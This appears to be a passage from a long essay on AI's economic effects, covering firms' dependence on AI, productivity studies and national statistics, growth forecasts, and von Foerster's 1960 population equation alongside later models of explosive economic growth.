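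The British survey has the most direct evidence on dependence. According to Ingham, only 14% of businesses considered AI tools of high or critical importance to their operations. This seems more likely to mean 14% of the businesses that use AI (about 4.5% of all British businesses) than 14% of all businesses (about 44% of those that use AI), because the question is in a chapter on the effects of AI. Either way, most businesses that use AI don't consider it very important.

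Managers could be wrong about this, because people often notice how much they need something only when it stops working. A better clue might be whether the firm has kept the people who used to do the work. Two thirds of American firms that use AI use it only to help people with their tasks. Of those that have handed tasks over to it, 71% have handed over only a small number. AI had reduced employment in 2% of firms. So in most firms the staff could presumably go back to the old way of working, though more slowly.

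That may not last. Of the organizations in McKinsey's survey that use AI, 14% said AI had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, and 39% expected it to do so in the next. Nearly a third had decided against buying at least one piece of software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Such a firm has become more dependent on AI without dismissing anyone, since it may have no vendor to call when the program breaks and perhaps nobody on the staff who understands the code.

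Michael Chui, who co-wrote the survey, says companies increasingly treat chatbots as "a necessary cost of doing business", like office software. Yet one in five respondents said that running costs had limited their organization's use of AI. This suggests that some of the use is optional, although firms also try to save electricity, which few of them could do without.

### Losing a supplier and losing AI

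On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Some firms lost access to them, whether or not they could do without them. The models came back on July 1. Lawfare covers the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

This tested dependence on two products from one company. A customer could fall back on a weaker model, move to another supplier or work without AI until the models were available again. A sensible customer would choose whichever option harmed its business least, which limits what anyone can learn from the result.

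Suppose that switching to another supplier would cost a firm $30,000, and doing the work by hand for those 19 days would cost $200,000. The firm switches and loses $30,000. It needs AI badly, though not Anthropic's, but an outsider who sees only that loss might conclude that it doesn't need AI much. A large loss would be more informative, because if the firm's cheapest option cost $150,000, working without AI would have cost at least that much.

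An ordinary service outage comes closer to showing what a firm loses by working without AI, because the firm can rarely change suppliers in an afternoon. But the outage lasts only a few hours, and most offices can put off that much work until the next day.

Adoption surveys don't show whether firms could do without AI. Willison's chart of the Census data shows use rising steadily in firms of every size from February to October 2026, with the withdrawal in the middle of that period, so there was no mass retreat from AI. But a firm that replaced Anthropic's model with another company's would have reported using AI before, during and after the withdrawal, however much trouble it had.

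Switching can take much longer than 19 days. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that removing Chinese AI models from American companies would take years, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Their examples included Airbnb and DoorDash. The models are open-weight, which means a company can download them and run them on its own computers. The developer can't switch off a copy that a customer already has, so customers are safe from the sort of interruption that Anthropic's users had. But a company that has adapted such a model to its own needs would have to redo that work with a replacement.

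The chairs regard the models as a security risk and want to keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, so they have a reason to stress how deeply the models are embedded. Even if "years" is right, it is an estimate of how hard it would be to replace one kind of model with another. A company that spent two years moving from a Chinese model to an American one would be using AI the whole time. Its managers might find the change slow and expensive and still not know whether the company could survive without either model.

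## What AI has done to productivity so far

Output per hour worked has grown faster in the United States since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s. Economists who have looked for AI's contribution have mostly found a small one, although firms have adopted the technology quickly. Electricity took decades to raise productivity, so a small early effect is not necessarily a bad sign.

### Forty years of electric motors

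Economists call inventions such as steam power and electricity general-purpose technologies. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, quote a definition of such a technology. It has a lot of room for improvement, has a broad range of uses, fits into many different products and processes, and works especially well with other technologies, existing or future. This definition is more careful than the "oxygen" metaphor but still broad. The accompanying list of examples includes the waterwheel, lasers and the internet, and David and Wright doubted that history had been long enough for so many revolutions. AI seems to fit the definition at least as well as lasers do. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, point out that AI is spreading widely, prompting other inventions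 and still improving.

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David replied in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, that people could have said the same of electricity in 1900. Factories had started using electric motors in the mid-1880s, but Devine (1983) found that steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power for driving machinery at the turn of the century. By 1929 electric motors supplied about 78%.

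In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Many owners first used electricity for a "group drive", in which each motor turned a section of shaft for several machines. The building and the order of work changed little. The larger gains came with the "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them all on one floor. The building could be lighter because it no longer had to hold up the shafts, and workers could change one department without stopping the whole plant.

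David and Wright explain that owners had good reason to wait, because replacing a factory that still worked was usually unprofitable and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. In the 1920s, when investment conditions were good, firms built new plants around the unit drive. Manufacturing output per unit of all inputs grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year.

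Electricity wasn't the only cause of the surge in productivity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 the hourly wage in industry, relative to prices, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade before, which gave employers another strong reason to get more out of each worker. David and Wright think the surge came from electrification and higher wages happening together, so productivity won't necessarily jump forty years after every big invention.

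### The J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) developed the electricity story into a theory about measurement called the productivity J-curve. Syverson (2026) explains that firms have to train staff and redesign their work before they benefit from AI. This is an investment, but standard accounts record only its cost. If the same employees built an office building instead, the accounts would count the building as output.

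Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year, or $10 million in all. One year it takes ten of them off their usual jobs to redesign the firm's work around AI. The other 90 produce $9 million, so measured output per worker falls by 10%, to $90,000. If the new design is worth $1 million, true output per worker is still $100,000.

The next year all 100 return to their usual work and produce $11 million. Measured output per worker is now $110,000, a rise of 22% in one year. Workers do produce 10% more than at the start, but part of that is a return on the earlier investment. If a $1 million asset should yield $300,000 a year to cover its wear and its cost, only $700,000 of the extra $1 million is a gain in efficiency. The official figures leave out the asset, so the whole $1 million appears as a gain in efficiency. Measured productivity is too low at first and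 too high later, which gives the curve its J shape.

According to *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that American productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure once they counted the hidden investment. Most of the difference came from computers and software, not AI. Syverson adds that productivity can look too low for well over a decade.

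This makes the theory hard to refute, because the firm's accounts for that year would look the same if the ten workers had wasted their time. *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) notes that American output per unit of all inputs has grown at close to its historical average rate during the AI boom, and calls this consistent with the early part of a J-curve. It is also consistent with AI having had little effect on productivity.

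Studies of individual firms are more useful because they can follow the same firm past the dip. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data on factories that adopted industrial AI, in which most firms improved in the medium term after an initial disruption. But the data predate the chatbot boom, and industrial AI, such as a system that inspects parts on an assembly line, is not much like a chatbot.

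*The Innovation Tax* (2026) looks at generative AI in American banks. Before adoption, the banks' return on assets was slipping relative to that of comparison banks. It was about 0.1 percentage points lower in the last quarter before adoption and 0.3 points higher in the quarter of adoption. The study treats this as a J-curve, which I doubt if a bank needs more than three months to reorganize its work. Return on assets also measures profit rather than productivity. The study dates adoption from a bank's first mention of generative AI in its official filings, and banks may prefer to announce adoption when business is good.

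### Customer support and programming

The clearest evidence of gains comes from studies of single tasks. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. The assistant, which suggested replies during customer chats, increased the number of problems agents solved per hour by an estimated 15% on average. Newer and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so it probably passed on some of what the best agents already knew.

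In a 2025 trial, however, AI slowed experienced programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes how METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

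The trial was small, its tools are now old, and the developers knew their code unusually well. Its most lasting result may be the 39-point gap between what the developers believed and what happened, because much of the other evidence consists of people's beliefs.

METR (2026) ran a second trial, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18% less time among the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time among the new recruits (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect.

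METR considers even these figures unreliable, because the developers who like AI most were avoiding the experiment. Some wouldn't join if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this problem worse. Withholding tasks can hide much of the gain. For example, if a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on five and makes no difference to the others, the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks where AI helps, the measured saving is only 14%. METR therefore thinks the real gain was probably larger than the measured one, but can't tell by how much.

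In a later survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value if, for example, a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard of little use in an hour instead of a week. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

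The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats that number as weak evidence. But together with the developers who refused to work without AI, it suggests that people can come to depend on a tool before anyone has measured how much it helps them.

### From faster tasks to better firms

If a task takes up a tenth of everyone's time at a firm, a 15% productivity gain on that task lets the firm produce about 1.5% more, provided that people use the time they save for something equally useful.

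Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) looked for such effects in Denmark by linking surveys about chatbots to official records of pay and hours. They covered about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, such as teaching, accounting and software development. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or about an hour a week. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1%. However, the records don't show output, so a worker could have produced 3% more without earning more or working fewer hours. The study also covers only the first two years after ChatGPT came out.

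Executives report something similar. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. Firms expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three. According to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the central banks of three countries and an Australian university put the same questions to executives in each country, so differences in wording can't account for the result.

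Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found more enthusiasm. Respondents reported gains, mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. But the measured gains were smaller than the ones executives perceived. This may be because new products take a while to bring in revenue, or the executives may be overestimating the gains, as METR's programmers did.

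*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by a group at MIT, stated that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. This is the most discouraging figure, and probably the most famous. The group reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and collected 153 survey responses at conferences, but none of these samples was random.

The 95% also depends on what the group counted. About 60% of organizations had looked into AI systems built for a particular business task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into full use. Critics objected that the 95% counts companies that never ran a pilot as failures. Of the organizations that did run one, a quarter put a system into full use. Nearly 40% of organizations had deployed general chatbots. The group also looked for returns about six months after a pilot, when the J-curve would lead you to expect a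 loss. It was developing technology for AI agents that learn and remember, which is roughly what it reported companies were missing.

### The national figures

In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported that American output per hour had risen 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the figure to 2.4% on December 8. That revision of 0.3 percentage points is larger than some estimates of what AI adds in a year, so one good quarter is weak evidence of AI's effect.

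Productivity has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. But the average since 1947 is 2.2%, so the slow 2010s may have been the unusual period. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the latest year, so whatever is helping the rest of the economy hasn't raised productivity there.

The timing doesn't fit AI very well either. Syverson finds that growth sped up in mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed and when AI investment was still small, though AI may be contributing by now. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that the causes mostly predate generative AI. Imas is more hopeful in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* He at first saw no gains in the national figures, but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision.

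AI use varies widely between industries, so comparing them should help. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), productivity in the information sector, one of the heaviest users of AI, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Syverson compared sectors across the whole economy and found that productivity growth had sped up more in those that used more AI, but the correlation was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The main exception is retail, which uses little AI but sped up a lot. Leaving it out more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson admits that doing so is risky.

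Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that a few industries account for most of the pickup in U.S. productivity and that AI adoption explains little of it. In the 1920s, by contrast, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main manufacturing groups. If AI is comparable to electricity, the economy has not yet reached the stage when factories were rebuilt around electric power.

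Building data centers for AI also adds to demand, whether or not the computers inside make anyone more productive. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated this effect using the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, data-center spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which doesn't count toward GDP. The building boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying stock market boom brought the total to about 0.6%.

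Furman, a Harvard economist who once advised President Obama, calculated that investment in computers and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). His calculation added up spending categories and didn't subtract imported equipment. But he also thought that without the investment boom, lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would have let other industries make up perhaps half of the lost growth.

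Furman's figure of 0.6% excludes any gain in productivity, the signs of which he calls "debatable and not large". Feng (2026) quotes his guess that AI has added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, in an interview for the Chinese outlet Yicai titled *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Furman thinks that perhaps one firm in ten has found a very productive way to use AI, that most haven't used it on a large scale, and that some are temporarily less productive because they hired people to work out what to do with it. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD, by contrast, calculates that output per unit of all inputs fell in 2026.

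### Three forecasts

PwC's *Sizing the Prize* (2017) forecast that AI could make the world economy up to 14% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be, a gain of $15.7 trillion. More than half of this was to come from consumers buying more because products had improved. A gain of that size isn't visible yet. For all of it to arrive in the remaining four years, AI would need to add more than three percentage points to world growth each year.

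Goldman Sachs (2023) predicted that generative AI would raise world GDP by 7% over ten years and add nearly 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth. The second forecast covers the ten years after AI comes into wide use, so it can't be fully checked for a long time. But Syverson estimates that productivity growth has recently risen from 1.5% to 2.2% a year. Even if AI caused all of that 0.7-point increase, it is only about half of what Goldman predicted. Futurism reported that by early 2026 Goldman's own economists doubted that AI had done much for the economy.

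Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, expected far less. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes his view that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from AI. His 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each one. Acemoglu started with an estimate that AI could help with 19.9% of the work in the economy and assumed that using it would be profitable for 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of the total. Experiments suggested that AI cut labor costs on such tasks by 27%. Since labor is only a little over half of all costs, the total saving on these tasks is 14.4%. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a 0.66% gain in output per unit of all inputs over ten years. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53% because some tasks are harder to learn than those in the experiments.

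The formula is reasonable, but some of the numbers in it are old. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from experiments with early chatbots. If AI were profitable for all the work it can help with, the gain would be 2.9%, and if the saving also doubled, it would be 5.7%. This is still much less than Goldman's forecast for America, which adds up to about 16% over ten years. The formula also covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and faster research.

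Acemoglu's ten-year forecast may already be too low. Fortune (2026) cites St. Louis Fed research that put the productivity gain from generative AI at 1.1% by late 2024, more than he expected in a decade, but that estimate relies on workers' own reports of the time they saved. Furman's estimate of half a point is close to Acemoglu's total, with several years of the forecast left. However, it is an informed guess about output per hour, which isn't quite what Acemoglu was forecasting.

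### Can AI install itself?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the delay is normal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Models can improve every few months, but firms take years to change their habits. Hospitals and courts have to be especially careful, because a system that does well in tests may fail on real cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they cite the electrification of factories as a precedent.

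The best reply is that an AI agent, unlike an electric motor, might be able to redesign the workplace around it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies must do a lot of extra work to make chatbots useful, but could bring in a capable agent much as they hire a remote employee. It would read the company's documents, join its message channels and use its existing software. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project added in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that workers can start using AI without waiting for their institutions to reorganize.

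AI's effect on productivity should appear first in software. The research group Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated those times, and OpenAI's engineers are not typical developers. The estimates also measure how much work the code would have taken, not how much it was worth. Still, the tools in METR's first trial could not have done anything like this.

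Other delays are harder for an agent to remove. Suppose an insurer needs ten months to rebuild its claims department around AI: six for software, two for training staff and two for getting a regulator's approval. If agents did the software work in one month, the project would still take five months, and even if they did it instantly, it would take four.

The insurer could also lose its customers to a new company that used AI from the start and so had nothing to rebuild. Much of the productivity gain from electricity likewise came from new factories. But the new insurer would need a license, money to pay claims and customers who trusted it, and AI agents can't supply those quickly.

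## The 1960 equation that reached infinity in November 2026

In November 1960 the journal Science published an equation in which the world's population became infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois had fitted it to population estimates covering almost two thousand years. That date has passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. Similar equations for the world economy reach infinity around the middle of this century, and AI is the main reason anyone takes them seriously.

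### People as a coalition

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so each extra fly makes survival harder for the others, and their number levels off. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that crowding might have the opposite effect on people, because they can communicate and form coalitions. A large enough coalition is almost like a single player in a game against nature, so more people could mean a safer and better life for each of them, which would speed up growth. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, says the difference is that people can think and bacteria can't.

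The 1960 paper uses "productivity" to mean births minus deaths per person per year, not output per hour. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that it rises with the number of people alive. They pointed to the growth of cities and mass communication as signs that people were forming a coalition, but their equation includes only the number of people and the date. Even a perfect fit would therefore be stronger evidence for the curve than for the explanation behind it.

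### Why one curve reaches infinity and another doesn't

Let N be the number of people and dN/dt the number added per year. If each person contributes the same amount a, whatever the size of the population, then dN/dt = aN. With a = 0.02, a village of 100 gains two people in a year and a town of 1,000 gains 20. Both grow by 2% a year and double about every 35 years. This is exponential growth, and it makes the population enormous but still finite on any given date.

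If each person's contribution is instead proportional to the population, it is aN rather than a, and the equation becomes dN/dt = aN². This is easiest to solve using 1/N. By the chain rule, 1/N changes at a rate of −(1/N²) × dN/dt = −(1/N²) × aN² = −a. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year and must reach zero on some date T. Before then, 1/N = a(T − t), so N = 1/(a(T − t)). This is hyperbolic growth, in which N becomes infinite at T.

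For example, suppose N is 200 billion divided by the number of years left until T. With 200 years left there are 1 billion people, with 100 there are 2 billion, with 50 there are 4 billion and with 25 there are 8 billion. The first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, the next takes 25, and so on. These times add up to 200 years, so infinitely many doublings happen before T.

The world's population grew roughly like this for a while. According to Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000), it reached 1 billion in 1804, 2 billion in 1927 and 4 billion in 1974, so one doubling took 123 years and the next took 47. If growth had stayed hyperbolic, the following doubling would have taken less than 25 years, but it took 48, and the population reached 8 billion in 2022.

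### The fit and the birthday

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, starting from the time of Christ, and chose the constants that minimized the squared errors. They also fitted the power in the formula instead of fixing it at 1. The result was N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99. The power is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the curve above, and 179 billion is the population the formula gives one year before it reaches infinity. The typical error was about 7%.

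For 1960, the formula has 66.87 years left. Raised to the power 0.99, that is 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.8 billion. The same calculation for other years gives the following:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, and von Foerster's birthday was November 13. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke. The 1960 paper's margin of error is 5.5 years either way, or roughly 2021 to 2032, which covers uncertainty about the constants but not the chance that the equation itself is wrong.

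Other parts of the paper are hard to take literally. Von Foerster and colleagues ran the equation backwards and calculated that the first human lived about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe. They also wrote that, since technology had always kept up with population, our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. By their formula and their figure for the world's land area, each person would have only one square meter about 11 hours before the population reached infinity.

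The paper also contains a small arithmetical error. Its general formula implies that the population doubles in about half the time remaining, or 34 years from 1960. But the paper gives this fraction as 0.445 instead of about 0.50, which results in 30 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, repeats the lower figure.

The concern about population growth seems to have been sincere. The paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat-like control that would hold the population steady, and calculates that this would require cutting the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that self-regulation was the real subject and that von Foerster didn't expect doomsday in 2026. Rocha is probably right about the date, but the 1960 paper describes the control as "extraordinarily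 difficult" to establish and mentions laws and heavy taxes on larger families, so it reads more like a plea for regulation than a forecast that regulation would come.

Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the paper's last page is almost entirely about it.

### What broke the trend

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Around then its figure, which had been too low, overtook the real one. But the trend in growth rates broke much earlier. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by about 2.1% a year, compared with 1.7% under the formula. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by 1.7% a year, compared with 2.2% under the formula. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate keeps rising, but the real rate peaked in 1968. For the next 25 years, the extra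 people from the earlier boom hid the slowdown from anyone who looked only at the total.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, revisited the question using population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N, where N is the world population, which falls in a straight line if growth is hyperbolic. The plot is nearly straight from about 1700 to 2000 and, if extended, reaches zero in 2030, close to the 1960 result. After 2000, the data depart from this line.

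Before 1700, however, Yakovenko found a different pattern. Growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE, then sped up slowly along a curve that would not have reached infinity until 3130. This seems to conflict with the 1960 paper's claim that Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. If Yakovenko is right, von Foerster's law describes only three centuries of growth rather than two millennia. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and shows that carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. That fits his explanation, but carbon dioxide would also have risen if something else had caused the population growth, because more people would burn more coal.

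The usual explanation for the slowdown is that a feedback loop between population and technology broke. More people have more ideas, such as a better plow, and everyone can use an idea without using it up. For most of history, the extra food from better plows allowed more children to survive, and they had more ideas in turn. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the acceleration of the last 10,000 years to labor, capital and technology all being able to accumulate in this way. The demographic transition then led people in richer countries to have fewer children, although they could afford to feed more. Extra output still paid for machines and research, but it no longer increased the population.

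This explanation also accounts for why output per person in the richest countries has grown at a fairly steady rate for about 150 years, which the population figures alone can't explain. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that if new ideas get harder to find, the number of people looking for them has to keep growing just to hold the growth rate steady. Steady growth is then about what one would expect if population still grows but no longer responds to wealth.

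### Infinite output in 2047

Economists have found the same kind of curve in the world's output. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a simple hyperbola to world GDP from year 1 to 1973. The curve accounts for 99.6% of the variation but reaches infinity in 1987. The paper prefers a slightly different curve for GDP, but the example shows that a close fit to past data guarantees little about even the next 14 years.

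Roodman (2020) made a more careful attempt in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. At the start of that period, perhaps 4 million people each lived on the equivalent of $400 a year. His model includes random shocks, so a plague or a war can throw the economy off course for centuries. He ran it forward from 2019 thousands of times. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of at least 30% by 2043. The world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year.

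Roodman shows where the acceleration comes from with a simple example. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much as before, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output to 6 × 6, or 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second, and it would grow 49-fold in the third, to 1,764.

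The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, avoids this explosion by assuming that labor and technology grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. Sandberg had noticed that economists tend to choose equations that can't explode, and Solow's is the best known. Roodman argues that once technology depends on investment, as it surely does to some extent, acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. He repeats the argument in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), where the median date is still 2047.

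But the example also needs the number of workers to grow by a larger factor in each round, which stopped happening. Roodman's own checks suggest the same problem. Output grew faster in the 19th century than his model predicted, and has grown more slowly than predicted since 1990. The range of 16 years, like von Foerster's 5.5, assumes that the model's structure is correct. Roodman acknowledges this, and admits that he can't tell whether the slowdown is permanent or a pause that may last a century.

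### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus (2017) asked what should be happening now if computers were about to make growth explode. He looked for those signs instead of extending a curve. He counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity, so his version doesn't involve infinity.

The outcome depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If computing becomes 1% cheaper compared with labor and firms respond by using 1.25% more of it for each worker, the elasticity is 1.25, and computing takes a growing share of their spending. Eventually almost all production comes from a resource that improves very quickly and helps to make more of itself. If firms use only 0.8% more, computing's share shrinks. Consumers have iPhones but, as Nordhaus writes, "they cannot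 eat the electronic output", so the economy can grow only as fast as the inputs that computers can't replace.

In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and computers that improve by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Robin Hanson observes in *Failed Singularity Model* that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. It also doesn't require machines that are smarter than people. Wages soar too, because the economy grows faster than labor's share of it shrinks.

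Nordhaus ran six tests on American data, and only two came out positive, both weakly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since built a tracker, *Tracking the economic singularity*, which keeps three of the tests and adds new ones.

| What should be happening | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
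| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster than output | Negative | Dropped because the effect could go either way |
| Information technology is a growing share of capital | Positive | Mild or strong, on three measures |
| Productivity is rising fast but statistics miss it | Negative | Dropped for lack of regular data |

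For the two positive tests, Nordhaus extended the trends and found that the economy was at least about a century from a singularity. Capital's share of income, for example, was rising by about half a percentage point a year and would not reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his simulation, until around 2100. This calculation seems too reassuring, because it assumes a constant rate of change when, under the theory, the change should speed up. Von Foerster had the reverse problem, because a rising hyperbola always reaches infinity at some date, whatever numbers go into it.

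Of the Stanford tracker's 12 indicators, two show strong evidence of a transformation, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". An indicator counts as mild evidence if it is above 80% of the values that the lab's simulations produce without a transformation, and as strong evidence if it is above 95%. About two or three of the 12 should show at least mild evidence by chance, and six do, which is slight evidence of a transformation. But several of the six measure much the same thing, the spread of software and computers, and the two strong ones continue upward trends that began long before chatbots. Output and productivity, where an explosion would have to appear, are among the neutral indicators.

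### If money could buy researchers

AI could restore the link between economic output and the number of researchers. A country that becomes twice as rich doesn't have twice as many children, and a child needs more than 20 years to become a scientist. But if AI could do research, the country could buy twice as many computers and run twice as many AI researchers on them, perhaps within a few years. Their ideas would increase output, which would fund still more researchers. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

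The growth equation from Sandberg, X′ = gX^φ, shows how much difference AI researchers could make. X is the stock of knowledge, and growth is explosive if φ is above 1. Suppose that φ is 0.5 when the number of researchers is fixed, so knowledge grows by a smaller percentage each year. If output rises in proportion to knowledge and a constant share of it pays for AI researchers, their number is also proportional to X. The equation then becomes X′ = gX^1.5, and growth is explosive. But if ideas get harder to find so quickly that φ is −0.5, the extra researchers raise the exponent only to 0.5, and the percentage growth rate still falls.

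The money also has to buy AI that can do all of a researcher's work. If AI does nine tenths of the work of developing a drug but people must still run the trials, the number of people available to run them will soon limit the number of drugs. This is Nordhaus's question about substitution, applied to research instead of the whole economy.

### Before and after the date

A population can't follow a hyperbola all the way to infinity. Even if every female of any age had one baby a year and nobody died, growth could not exceed about 50% a year. In von Foerster's formula, growth passes that rate in late 2024, two years before the population becomes infinite. The economic versions must break down too, because new ideas take time to spread. Roodman notes that his example produces gigantic but never infinite numbers when worked through one generation at a time.

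The formula gives no way to predict what will replace it. Yakovenko adds a term that turns the singularity into a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, after which the population falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. The physicist Sergei Kapitza started from the same hyperbola and expected the population to level off. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy can use up, the explosive growth in his model turned into a collapse. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a hyperbola to a list of evolutionary milestones that Kurzweil had used, found a singularity in 2029, and concluded that change would start to slow around then.

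Yakovenko's peak of 8.23 billion people already looks too low. His figure for 2023 was 8.06 billion, and the world has been adding about 70 million people a year, so the population probably passed his peak around the end of 2025. On November 13, 2026, it was still growing by a little less than 1% a year.

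## Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years

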